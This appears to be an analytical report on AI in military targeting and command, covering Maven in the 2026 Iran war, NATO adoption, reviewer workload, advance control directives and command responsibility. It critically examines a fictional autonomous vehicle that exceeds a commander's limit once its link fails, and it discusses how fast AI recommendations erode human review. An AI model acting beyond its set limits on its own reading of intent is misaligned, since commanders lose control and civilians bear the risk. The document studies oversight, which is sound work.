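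NATO's planners expect far larger attacks. In the U.S. Army's *Media Roundtable with Brig. Gen. Carpenter*, an American commander in Europe says that his forces and their allies must be able to defeat 600 to 1,200 missiles and long-range drones every 24 hours. That averages one every 72 to 144 seconds across a whole theatre, but an attacker would send them in waves, so a single battery might face ten at once and its crew would have 15 seconds for all of them.

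Ukraine has already handed some of these decisions to machines. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes an interceptor called Octopus that is designed to find and destroy Russian drones without a person approving each interception. The piece argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths, including among civilians. It gives no figures, but the argument is plausible, particularly because Ukraine has closed its skies to airliners. In the Gulf in 1988, such an interceptor would have shared the air with passenger flights.

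The article also points out that a 2023 Pentagon directive permits weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision in time-critical defence, for example of a base against a mass attack. Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, reach a similar position for NATO air forces. They expect people to move from "in" to "on" the loop as the tempo rises, and would take them out of it only in exceptional, predefined situations such as missile defence. Even then, they would accept only software that follows fixed rules and has been tested extensively, because systems that learn may propose unpredictable solutions.

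Verney and Vinçotte are retired French officers who work for Airbus, which has a commercial interest in this kind of combat system. They see no evident ethical problem with keeping people on the loop if the AI is reliable. That conclusion seems hasty, because a pilot needs about as long to decide whether to veto a recommendation as to decide whether to approve it, and if the pilot runs out of time, the recommendation goes ahead.

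### Ukraine and the volume of targets

In attack, the other problem is whether people can still judge the targets they approve. The Cipher Brief reports that a Ukrainian AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week in video from drones and cameras. The platform does not fire weapons; people check the targets and decide which ones deserve scarce munitions. Ukrainian officials say it should filter information for human judgement, not replace it. The Cipher Brief asks when exhausted analysts start to approve recommendations they can no longer really evaluate, but does not show that this has happened in Ukraine.

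The question is more pressing there because front-line units have only 50% to 60% of the people they should have, and Russian forces hunt the drone operators. One brigade reported losing up to 70% of its operators in a week. An army in this position has reason to automate even if reaction time doesn't matter, because automation can protect operators by removing them from the front. Even so, the article describes full autonomy as rare, and most systems still have a person in or on the loop.

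### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of AI in targeting. The American company Palantir built the best-known AI tool used in the war, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven.

On 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said that his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets and that AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days. He added that humans would "always make final decisions" about what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he did not name any particular AI system. Cooper told a Pentagon briefing on 16 April that "humans are always in the loop", as New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026) reports. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by a US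 Air Force officer, cites a Central Command fact sheet for a total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, which works out to about 340 a day.

These statements do not include how long officers spent on each review or how many recommendations they rejected. Cooper could be truthful and human control still weak, because an officer who has 90 seconds per recommendation also makes the final decision.

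Reporters connect Maven, which also ran Anthropic's language model Claude, with more than 1,000 strikes in the first 24 hours of the campaign. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a Washington think tank's count of 300 to 500 targets a day once the campaign had settled down. The Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on Maven's performance, so the article's claim that it played a central role is an assumption. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the time for reviewing each target was "exceedingly small" and that he expected mistakes.

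The worst known mistake came on the first day, when American strikes hit a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor gives 156 dead, including 120 children. A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published their report or confirmed these findings, and in October an official said the investigation was still going on.

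凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, gives more detail. The site had once been military, but commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

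If this account is right, the military had seven years to correct the file on a fixed building, so the error at Minab did not come from too little time for one decision. The volume of targets is a more likely cause, because on a day with a thousand targets few officers would reopen an old file that looked complete. That is an inference, since nobody outside the investigation knows how long anyone spent on this target. Even a reviewer with an hour would have missed the school if they had looked only at the main database.

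### Maven in NATO

NATO bought its own version of Maven on 25 March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). The system reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and NATO has cleared it for classified networks and for real missions as well as exercises. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* still described the capability as "initial" in late November, possibly referring to a different milestone.

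The official texts explain what the system is for but not who makes the decisions. Janes quotes a 2025 NATO press release that lists targeting, planning and "accelerated decision-making" among its uses. The Joint Warfare Centre describes only one use in any detail, and it is modest. In an exercise, Maven automated the script and the responses of the opposing side. 24 Канал's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* relays from The Times a much bigger claim by Palantir's British head: in a war, NATO would plan its operations and strike its targets through Palantir's software. His company sells the software, so his claim is weak evidence of what NATO intends.

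SIGNAL Media's *NATO's ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* interviews two American officers who lead the task force for NATO's Maven system, which has more than 10,000 users. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, said that machines must communicate directly with each other to coordinate weapons on land fast enough, and that "the human can only get involved when they have to". Lubecke added that people should keep "some agency" so that they can turn the fight if it is going badly. Lubecke was speaking in an interview, not stating policy, but described human involvement as the exception, whereas AJP-3 describes command as deliberate and human.

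Lubecke also described a safeguard that adds no delay. If a nation supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, the software can keep that image out of the targeting process. A person makes the decision beforehand, and the software applies it thousands of times.

His colleague Colonel Arnel David told Forces News that NATO's generals and admirals support the system and that resistance comes from the "frozen middle", officers of his own rank who would rather stick with PowerPoint. Some of this resistance is surely inertia. However, colonels and their staffs would also have to question the software's recommendations, so a headquarters would be unwise to treat all their reluctance as a fault.

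NATO's exercises suggest why its officers want fast decisions. At Dynamic Front in February 2026, the planning figure for what commanders must be able to track and strike was 1,500 targets in 24 hours, according to Stars and Stripes' *NATO artillery exercise tests cross-border “kill chain” across Europe* (2026). The "kill chain" is the process from detecting a target to destroying it. NATO officials also plan a zone on the eastern flank where only unmanned systems would operate, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO eastern deterrence strategy takes shape around autonomous zone* (2026).

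### Can human oversight keep pace?

Summers, writing for War on the Rocks in October 2026, argues that human command cannot survive fast decision cycles in its present form, and that Western militaries must either give up the speed AI offers or change how they oversee targeting. A thousand strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision, a pace the existing review process was not designed for. Summers also argues that AI differs from earlier military technology because it reaches the verdict itself, rather than informing human decisions or carrying them out. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes more continuity, from mechanical bombsights through guided bombs to AI, with each step moving more of the work from the operator to the machine.

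The 86 seconds is the average gap between strikes. It would be the time per decision only if one team decided on every strike in turn and had prepared none of them before the war. Ten teams working in parallel would have over 14 minutes for each strike. A more useful measure is the number of reviewers who would have to be on duty at any moment, which the table gives for a quick review of six minutes and a thorough one of an hour. The last row is a US Air Force goal, reported in Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, that the service has not reached.

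| Setting | Volume | Average gap | Reviewers on duty, 6 minutes each | Reviewers on duty, 1 hour each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented headquarters | 80 an hour | 45 seconds | 8 | 80 |
| Iran war, first day | 1,000 a day | 86 seconds | about 4 | about 42 |
| Dynamic Front | 1,500 a day | 58 seconds | about 6 | about 63 |
| Avengers in Ukraine | 12,000 a week | 50 seconds | about 7 | about 71 |
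| US Air Force goal | 1,000 an hour | 3.6 seconds | 100 | 1,000 |

The rows count different things, since an object that Avengers identifies is not yet a proposed strike. Spending an hour on each target from the first day of the Iran war would have taken about 125 people in three shifts, and the United States had about 50,000 service members in the region. Real reviews are more demanding, because a single target may require an intelligence officer, a lawyer and a weapons expert, and few commanders have the authority to approve strikes. But people could still review the volume in every row except the last if armed forces assigned enough of them to the work.

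Armed forces buy this software partly to employ fewer people. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of those 2,000 presumably read reports and noticed things. A tenth of the people saved could have given every target on that first day an hour of review. Summers is right that the present arrangement fails at this pace, but a shortage of reviewers explains much of the failure, and that shortage is easier to fix than the speed of human thought.

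Summers proposes redesigning oversight with AI's help. Software could point out precedents and allies' sensitivities, or act as a permanent red team that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. People would still make the judgements that no rule can settle. Summers gives the example of an enemy commander who is a lawful target but is in secret ceasefire talks and about to disappear from view. A legal adviser can say whether the strike is lawful, but deciding whether to carry it out takes more than legal judgement.

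In the invented headquarters, such a red team might flag 20 of the 80 recommendations each hour as doubtful. Two officers could then give each of these six minutes. This improves on 90 seconds for every recommendation if the red team picks the right 20. Nobody would look at the other 60, though, and a program that had learned from the same outdated database would not have flagged the school in Minab. Summers concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saves, and that AI may shape which options a commander ever sees.

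Time pressure makes this second problem worse. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) begins with aircraft that have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on the screen. An officer with an hour might ask about the other buildings, but with a few minutes, the officer is left deciding whether to bomb the highlighted one.

### Will competition force armed forces to delegate?

Some officials think the side that keeps slow human checks will lose. Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the AI strategy of the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, in a memo of 9 January (Department of War, 2026). According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, he wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commanders have been more cautious in public. One of them, in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill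 chain,' not control it*, distinguishes between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The same article asserts that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing people.

Two hypothetical armies each take ten minutes to find an enemy gun and fire at it. One lets software do everything and cuts this to one minute. The other now loses its guns before they can fire, so it does the same. Both then fire within a minute, neither has gained an advantage, and no person checks the targets on either side.

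This argument is strongest if the human decision takes most of the time. Suppose that nine of the ten minutes are spent finding the gun, passing on its position and choosing a battery, and one is spent getting a person's approval. Automating the first three steps would cut the total to little more than a minute, even with a person still approving the strike. Removing that person would save one more minute. That minute can matter a lot in a duel between guns, but it hardly ever matters against a bridge, a depot or a barracks, so the enemy does not force a military to remove human approval for those targets.

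Summers accepts that the West has to match its opponents' capabilities but thinks restraint also has military value, because it holds alliances together and keeps voters supportive of a war. That may well be true, but it answers the competitive argument better for campaigns than for single engagements, because those benefits would not help a crew whose opponent fires first.

### The case for slower command

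Most decisions in a headquarters are not split-second contests with an opponent. The standard American process for planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours, and NATO's planners leave subordinate commanders time to make their own plans. CSET thinks AI could shorten the 72-hour process and save manpower while preserving human judgement. The main obstacle it found was access to data, much of which sits in slides and in spreadsheets that only one unit uses. If the data arrives late, the delay comes from how it is stored rather than from the commander.

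Faster analysis can also give people more time. In the missile example, quicker classification raised the time left for the human from 15 seconds to 23. The head of US Air Force special operations credits AI with cutting the time for a threat warning to reach a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A crew that learns of a missile battery that much earlier can think about how to avoid it.

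Whether commanders get this benefit depends on what they do with the time saved. Suppose staff work takes 60 of the 72 hours, which leaves the commander 12 hours to think. If software halves the staff work, the commander has 42 hours. But if the headquarters uses the gain to run the whole cycle in 36 hours, the commander has only 6 and has to decide twice as often. Competition pushes headquarters towards the shorter cycle.

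Those who favour slower command can also accept machine speed where it is unavoidable. A missile defence has the narrow task of stopping objects that are already attacking, and people can switch it off. Using one does not require a headquarters to choose targets for attack at the same pace. The boundary between defence and attack is not perfectly clean, since some people will want to call a strike on a missile launcher "defensive", but commanders usually have more than 15 seconds to decide whether to strike a launcher on the ground.

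Speed may not even bring victory. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the computerised sensors that the United States used to look for North Vietnamese supply lines in Laos were at best mildly successful, and the enemy fooled them easily. NATO went on to build systems for the systematic targeting of Soviet forces, but by the end of the Cold War there was no conclusive evidence that such targeting worked. These cases are a reason not to assume that faster targeting wins wars, although they don't show that NATO's systems would have failed, since the alliance never had to fight the Soviet Union.

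Hasty action can also start or widen a war. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that such systems may recommend escalation because they pursue tactical gains and give too little weight to political consequences. For example, software might detect bombers lining up on a runway across a tense border and recommend destroying the runway within ten minutes. Waiting could mean losing a base if the bombers are about to attack, but if they are on exercise, the strike would start a war that a telephone call might have prevented. An opponent that knows its bombers could be destroyed within ten minutes also has a reason to launch them early.

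### Engagement, targeting process and campaign

In an engagement against a fast missile, the division between human command and machine control does not hold. In Pigeau and McCann's account, deciding when to open fire is command, even for a soldier with a rifle, and here the machine makes that decision. A person may still have meaningful control through earlier decisions, as the captain of the ship did, but nobody is commanding in those 50 seconds. Most engagements are slower, and a drone operator who picks out a truck can still command in the ordinary sense. There is little public evidence on the fast cases, and it would help to know how often automatic defences fired at the wrong target in 2026 and how often a supervisor with a few seconds to act stopped them.

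The division between human command and machine-supported control is most fragile in targeting, because it can fail even when people have signed every form. It holds if there are enough reviewers for the number of recommendations and if they can see more than the software shows them. Reports on the Iran war suggest, but do not prove, that these conditions were missing at least on the first day. There is also no good evidence that the software protects civilians in other ways. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early American use of AI in Somalia had reduced harm.

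Armed forces could, without revealing any targets, publish the average review time and the share of recommendations that officers reject. A rejection rate close to zero could mean excellent software or inattentive officers. Tests that insert deliberate errors into the recommendations would distinguish the two. The unpublished Minab report may contain some of the missing information.

The division between human command and machine-supported control can hold at the level of a campaign. Commanders and governments have days or weeks to decide what a war is for, which risks they accept and when to stop, so they don't need software to answer these questions in seconds. But they can still fail to ask these questions. Cooper says that the United States achieved its military objectives in under 40 days. Yet O'Connor reports that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still striking American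 forces, and crews hardly dared to take ships through the Strait of Hormuz. According to press reports, Cooper told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Feldstein thinks that leaders mistook the speed and scale of the strikes for victory.

Leaders made that mistake before AI existed, so the software may have had little to do with it. The war cannot be rerun at a slower pace to find out, so a more practical test would be to examine how Central Command's senior officers spent the hours that AI saved them. The official accounts do not cover this, but the total of 13,000 targets suggests that the officers spent much of that time choosing more targets.

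## Commanding in advance through intent, limits and delegation

A commander who has 15 seconds to judge an incoming missile may have had hours to prepare. The usual answer to the problem of speed is therefore prior control, in which a person decides beforehand what a machine may do and need not approve each act. Armed forces already command people in advance, so they have a theory of how to direct people they cannot watch. It is less clear how much of that theory applies to machines.

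### What a commander can fix beforehand

Rules of engagement are the most familiar advance instructions. In AJP-3, NATO describes them as defining the circumstances, conditions, degree and manner in which forces may use force. The North Atlantic Council authorises them, and commanders at any level can request changes if their task requires it. Soldiers interpret these rules during an operation, but most weapons need instructions closer to a list of settings.

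Suppose a commander wants to send six munitions to circle over the far bank of the river and strike bridging vehicles. The commander could set these limits:

- Target type: trucks carrying bridge sections, and no other vehicles.
- Area: a two-kilometre stretch of the bank without houses.
- Duration: 40 minutes, after which the munitions disarm themselves and land.
- Number of engagements: three strikes, after which an officer has to renew the authorisation.
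- Conditions for stopping: a munition breaks off if it loses its position or its camera image becomes too poor.

The limit on target type depends on the software identifying targets correctly, so it fails if the software mistakes a timber lorry for a bridging truck. The limits on area and duration are more robust because they need only a working clock and navigation. A munition that has already landed cannot hit the lorry, even if its software misidentifies it. The limit on engagements also helps the commander check assumptions. If the commander expected two trucks and the munitions have already struck three, either the intelligence or the software was probably wrong, and someone should find out which before the fourth strike.

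Testing shows how far the commander can rely on the settings. If the software misidentifies nothing in 300 independent trials, its developers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1% in conditions like those of the trials. If they held all 300 trials in summer, the result is weak evidence of how well the software identifies trucks under snow.

### Mission command

Settings determine what a system does in cases that someone has thought of. For other cases, NATO relies on mission command, in which the superior sets out what to achieve and why, and subordinates decide how. AJP-01 states that subordinates may choose where to make their main effort, which risks to take and how to synchronise their activities. Suppose a company has orders to hold a bridge so that refugees can cross, and the refugees start to use a ford upstream. A captain who knows the purpose of the orders, and not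 just the task, can move troops to the ford without asking.

According to AJP-3, the commander's intent should help the force to pursue its mission without further orders when events depart from the plan, and it should include a clear statement on protecting civilians.

NATO bases mission command on trust and mutual understanding. Trust develops through shared experience and requires both sides to be willing to accept mistakes. Mutual understanding comes from common training and doctrine. According to AJP-01, people can act successfully on the commander's intent when communications are poor only if they think and act with a high degree of unity. AJP-01 warns that hastily assembled or multinational forces may find this difficult, so even some human units do not fully meet the conditions.

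The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) places mission command at one end of a spectrum of ways to command people. At the other end is prescriptive command, in which commanders give detailed orders and leave subordinates little freedom. Lieutenant General John Monash used both when his corps captured the French village of Hamel in 1918. He let his subordinates replace his preferred tank-led attack with one led by infantry, but once the fighting started he insisted that everyone follow the plan. The corps took the village and the surrounding high ground within 93 minutes.

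The Australian Defence Force generally prefers mission command but considers prescriptive command appropriate where a miscalculation could be disastrous. The settings on the munitions are an extreme form of prescriptive command. Machines are well suited to it because they follow a time limit more reliably than most people do. Anyone who extends mission command to machines makes the much bigger claim that a machine will act sensibly when its settings no longer fit the situation.

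### Delegating to something that cannot answer for itself

NATO's AJP-3 describes delegating authority "from a commander to a subordinate commander". The superior can never delegate more authority than they received, and can always change the conditions of the delegation. They must state their intentions and restrictions clearly, and should identify which decisions they will keep. The subordinate remains responsible to the superior for carrying out the task.

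The rule that commanders cannot delegate more authority than they have applies easily to machines. If the rules of engagement forbid a brigade commander from firing across a border, the commander may not program a munition to do so either, and software could enforce this limit. A commander can change the conditions only while a link to the munition exists.

Responsibility does not carry over at all, because software cannot be held accountable. Delegating to a captain adds a person who can refuse an unlawful order and must account for what happened, whereas launching a munition adds no such person. It is more accurate to say that the commander exercises their own authority through the munition, and that the responsibility a captain would have shared stays with the commander and those who built and tested the weapon.

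*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a general framework for handing tasks to AI, defines delegation as including a transfer of responsibility and accountability. It also describes today's AI agents as "severely lacking" in the capacity to make moral decisions. By that definition, a commander can give a munition a task and limits but cannot fully delegate to it.

### Meaningful human command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue that commanders can treat machines as subordinates under mission command. They want this idea to replace meaningful human control, which they define as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. They think such control assumes a machine with little autonomy and a superior who micromanages it. They also argue that the enemy can jam a constant link to an operator, and that waiting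 for a person wastes the machine's speed. They add that armed forces assign responsibility through command, not according to who operates the machine. Their alternative, "human command, AI-supported control", is almost the same as the division between human command and machine-supported control that this report examines.

The charge of micromanagement is fair against any standard that requires an operator to watch the system throughout, but neither HFM-330's account nor the tracking and tracing conditions require this. A captain who sets limits for a ship's missile defence is not micromanaging it. The disagreement is therefore partly about words, but Hepworth and colleagues also make the substantial claim that a machine could work from a commander's purpose as well as from settings.

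They support this by revising an assessment that R. J. Bunker published in 2020 of whether the principles of mission command apply to machines:

| Principle | Bunker's rating, 2020 | Revised rating, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | In some contexts | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | In some contexts | Yes |
| Mission orders | In some contexts | Yes |
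| Disciplined initiative | In some contexts | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

The rating for trust is "no" because a machine cannot trust its commander in return. Hepworth and colleagues think the commander's confidence in the machine may be enough if the machine is reliable and people oversee it. They also warn that soldiers' confidence in a machine may be misplaced. For example, a supply vehicle might follow the platoon sergeant everywhere because of a quirk in its algorithm, and the platoon might take this for loyalty.

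The "yes" for shared understanding is harder to accept. It means that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent. But Hepworth and colleagues write that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". A commander cannot check for a quality that nobody can measure, so this "yes" is better read as a goal for engineers. The "yes" for risk acceptance also covers only part of the principle. Software can estimate the risk of a route, but accepting that risk remains the commander's job because it means being prepared to answer for the result.

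The revised ratings rest partly on recent progress in AI and partly on a fictional story. In the story, a soldier is badly wounded, and enemy air defences rule out a helicopter. The commander entrusts the casualty to an autonomous ground vehicle, which proposes three routes. The commander picks one that runs partly under trees and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. If a deviation from the route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

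Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2% to 3% and stays within the limit. A fallen tree then blocks the way, and the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without waiting. The commander receives the notification partway through the detour and approves. The casualty reaches the hospital in time.

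Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and most commanders would probably welcome it. On an hour's drive, 5% is three minutes and 7% is just over four. But they made up the outcome, so the story is not evidence that a real vehicle would choose as well. The vehicle in the story also breaks a limit as soon as nobody can enforce it, based on its own interpretation of the commander's intent.

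The same reasoning would be dangerous in a weapon. Suppose one of the munitions over the river loses its link and detects a bridging truck 200 metres outside its area. Striking the truck would serve the intent of stopping the crossing, just as the detour served the commander's intent. But the commander may have drawn the boundary there because of the houses behind it.

One remedy is to let weapons use initiative only to exercise more restraint, so that a munition may stop early on its own but may never widen its area. This rule would not suit the ambulance vehicle, because restraint would leave someone who needs surgery waiting beside a fallen tree. Commanders should therefore specify which limits are firm, such as the boundary near the houses, and which can be relaxed, such as the 5% limit.

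### Advance control directives

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, an earlier chapter with the same main title, proposes a procedure for working out such limits. It is based on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. An advance control directive would record what an autonomous system may do when people cannot usefully intervene because events are too fast, events are too slow to hold anyone's attention, or there are too many systems to follow.

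The planning follows eight functions of command described by the historian Martin van Creveld:

1. The unit collects information about its own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather.
2. It builds a digital model of the battlefield.
3. The commander, legal advisers and technical and operational experts assess scenarios in this model.
4. They compare different ways of achieving the objectives.
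5. They make decisions in the simulated scenarios, which give the system its options and the conditions that trigger them.
6. They turn these decisions into sequences of actions.
7. They write the orders, send them and check that the system interprets them properly.
8. They use feedback from the simulations to adjust the system's settings.

The directive would describe the system, the conditions it can work in and the missions it may carry out. It would also cover the law, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged equipment and the records the system must keep. Devitt leaves each country to set the limits.

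The proposal's best feature is that simulation can change the speed of events. A decision that would take 15 seconds in battle can take an hour in the simulation, with a lawyer present, and weeks of uneventful surveillance can pass in a few minutes. This allows the deliberation that NATO's description of command in AJP-3 calls for and that there is no time for in battle.

Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine are not linked to important outcomes, because conditions change rapidly and the conversations behind the directives rarely cover what actually happens. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, does not change its mind, and that people can restrict what it does. This makes the machine more predictable, but if it follows the directive in a situation that nobody discussed, it may do exactly the wrong thing. In a hospital, doctors and relatives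 can at least interpret the patient's wishes.

Patients also consent to risks to their own bodies, whereas the people a munition might hit have not consented to the risk. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders take no risk themselves, and replies that they risk legal liability and lasting moral distress. Those risks give commanders a reason to be careful but give civilians no say, so the legal adviser has to represent civilians' interests in the planning.

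### Six hours of automated defence

Suppose the headquarters near the river expects a drone attack, and the commander authorises an automated battery to defend it from 20:00 to 02:00. The airspace is closed to civilian flights. The battery may fire without further approval at any object that is within 15 kilometres, below 1,000 metres and flying towards the headquarters, unless the object sends an identifying signal, either a friendly code or a transponder signal. The battery alerts the duty officer after 12 engagements and stops firing if its radar fails a self-check.

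At 23:10, an air ambulance enters the area on its way to a hospital beyond the headquarters. An electrical fault has disabled its radio and transponder, and the pilot is flying low to stay under the clouds. The staff had not considered this case. The table shows how the directive applies to it and to four variations.

| Situation | Result under the directive |
| --- | --- |
| The transponder is working | The battery holds its fire |
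| The aircraft is flying at 2,500 metres | The battery holds its fire |
| The aircraft arrives at 02:05 | The battery holds its fire because the authorisation has expired |
| The radar has failed its self-check | The battery holds its fire, at drones as well |
| The aircraft is low and silent at 23:10 | The battery fires |

The directive also establishes who authorised the shot and on what terms, but it cannot identify the object or show whether the commander would still want these rules if they knew about the ambulance. If the commander followed NATO's advice, their intent included protecting civilians. The battery, however, checks only the criteria, and the ambulance meets them all. A human gunner might have wondered why a drone was following the road to the hospital.

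The staff should have foreseen a dead transponder. Boardman and McNeish call for thinking through the contingencies beforehand, and by that standard the directive would be defective. But better planning reduces the number of surprises and can't eliminate them. Even after the staff have added a rule for ambulances, a damaged friendly drone may be unable to send its code.

The staff can, however, give a person time to deal with surprises. At 200 kilometres an hour, the ambulance takes four and a half minutes to cover 15 kilometres. If an interceptor needs one minute to reach it, an officer has three and a half minutes to look through a camera or telephone air traffic control. A missile at 900 metres per second covers the same distance in under 17 seconds. The directive applies the same rule to both, although only the missile is too fast for a person to check. A narrower directive would let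 the battery fire by itself only at fast objects and refer slow ones to the officer.

Checking each object protects the ambulance as long as few objects arrive together. If 30 slow drones come at once and each check takes 30 seconds, one officer can check seven in the available time, so the headquarters needs five officers. With fewer, the commander has to decide in advance whether the battery may fire without checks during a mass attack.

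The risk also grows with the length of the authorisation. If a stray civilian aircraft enters the area about once every 200 hours, the chance of at least one entering is about 3% in six hours and about 57% in a week. Splitting the six hours into six separate authorisations reduces the 3% risk only if someone checks the airspace before each renewal.

### Two objections

Intent cannot foresee every situation, and Devitt herself quotes Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, on how talent works outside the rules. Narrower limits reduce the problem. Another reply is that people have a duty to suspend the system when conditions change. The law of war already requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, but this depends on someone recognizing the change. If the hospital reports at 23:05 that an ambulance is overdue, the warning helps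 only if it reaches an officer who can stop the battery.

Suspension also carries risks. If the officer stops the battery for ten minutes, drones can get through, and an enemy who learns of the rule may send drones that fly like ambulances. For the munitions over the river, stopping usually means no more than a missed opportunity, so they should stop whenever there is serious doubt. Because people may die if the battery stops, its commander needs to decide beforehand who may suspend it, for how long and what other protection the headquarters will have.

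The second objection is that "command" may become a label for weaker control. A commander could write two sentences of intent, launch a machine, stop supervising it and still claim to command it. Hepworth and colleagues would give robots the equivalent of a rank to symbolise what they are fit to do, which could make it sound as if a responsible subordinate were in charge. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross takes a stricter view, arguing that people must effectively supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

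Defenders of meaningful human command can reply that command brings stricter accountability. The Australian Defence Force holds commanders accountable for whatever happens under their command, regardless of whether they knew about it or were at fault. This identifies someone to blame but gives that person no influence over the machine.

Mission command was always meant to include supervision. Australian doctrine tells commanders to "trust and verify", and it requires subordinates to report back regularly so that the commander's decisions reflect the actual battle. Hepworth and colleagues likewise expect a machine to confirm its orders and send updates. But they recommend meaningful human command especially for places where communications fail. The updates stop there, so the commander's influence depends entirely on the limits set beforehand.

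Armed forces could test whether those limits give the commander enough control. Before the launch, officers who did not write the directive could describe cases it does not mention, such as the silent ambulance or the truck just outside the boundary. The commander would predict what the system will do in each case, and the staff would run the case in the simulator. If the predictions are often wrong, the commander should narrow the limits or postpone the launch.

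## Who is responsible when AI supports an allied operation

However carefully a commander sets limits in advance, some strikes that rely on AI will kill the wrong people. Suppose the software in the river headquarters labels six vehicles under some trees as bridging trucks, with 94% confidence. The commander has ten minutes to decide. The footage looks right, and J2 reports that enemy engineers used the same road yesterday, so the commander approves a strike. The vehicles turn out to be timber lorries, and five drivers die, though nobody in the headquarters wanted to harm a civilian.

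### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Responsibility here means the duty to see that people carry out a task properly. Accountability means having to answer for the result, for instance to a superior or a public inquiry, and accept the consequences for one's career. Legal liability means a court can punish someone or order them to pay compensation.

Responsibility, accountability and criminal liability can fall on different people. If a ship runs aground while its captain is asleep, the officer of the watch was responsible for steering it safely, but the captain is also accountable and may lose the command. Neither has committed a crime unless one of them was negligent.

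NATO's *AJP-3* treats personal responsibility and accountability as parts of command, while liability comes from national and international law. The terms are confusing because lawyers use "command responsibility" for a form of liability.

### The law of command responsibility

Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, obliges states to make commanders prevent breaches of the law of war by the people under them, and stop and report any that occur. Under article 86, a subordinate's breach does not excuse a superior who knew of it, or had information that should have revealed it, but did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

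Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control when the crimes result from a failure to control those forces properly. This applies only if the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures against them. The United States has not ratified the Rome Statute, but an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on a similar principle in 1945.

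Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate, as when a captain learns that a platoon is shooting prisoners and does nothing. That requirement is hard to meet in the case of the timber lorries. Software is not a person under command and cannot form the intent that most war crimes require. The gunners committed no crime either, because they fired at what their orders described and had no reason to doubt that description. Without a subordinate's crime, the commander cannot bear command responsibility.

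The test of knowledge doesn't fit well either. Suppose trials have shown that 2% of the software's flags are wrong. A commander who strikes 300 flagged objects should expect about six mistakes but cannot know which six. This differs from knowing that a particular platoon is about to commit a crime.

Command responsibility still applies to the people who work with the software. If officers approve strikes they know are unlawful and blame the program, a commander who knows this and lets them continue may be liable for their crimes.

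An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, cites articles 86 and 87 as the legal basis for reviews that would spread accountability for AI-supported strikes across a unit. This is reasonable up to a point, since commanders who must prevent breaches need to know how their units make decisions. But a program's mistake does not count as a subordinate's crime under the two articles. It is more natural to ask whether the commander's own decision to attack was lawful.

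### What a reasonable commander would do

The law of war judges an attack by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. In 1944, the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to the Norwegian region of Finnmark to slow a Soviet pursuit that mostly never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because the danger as he saw it could justify the decision, even though he was mistaken.

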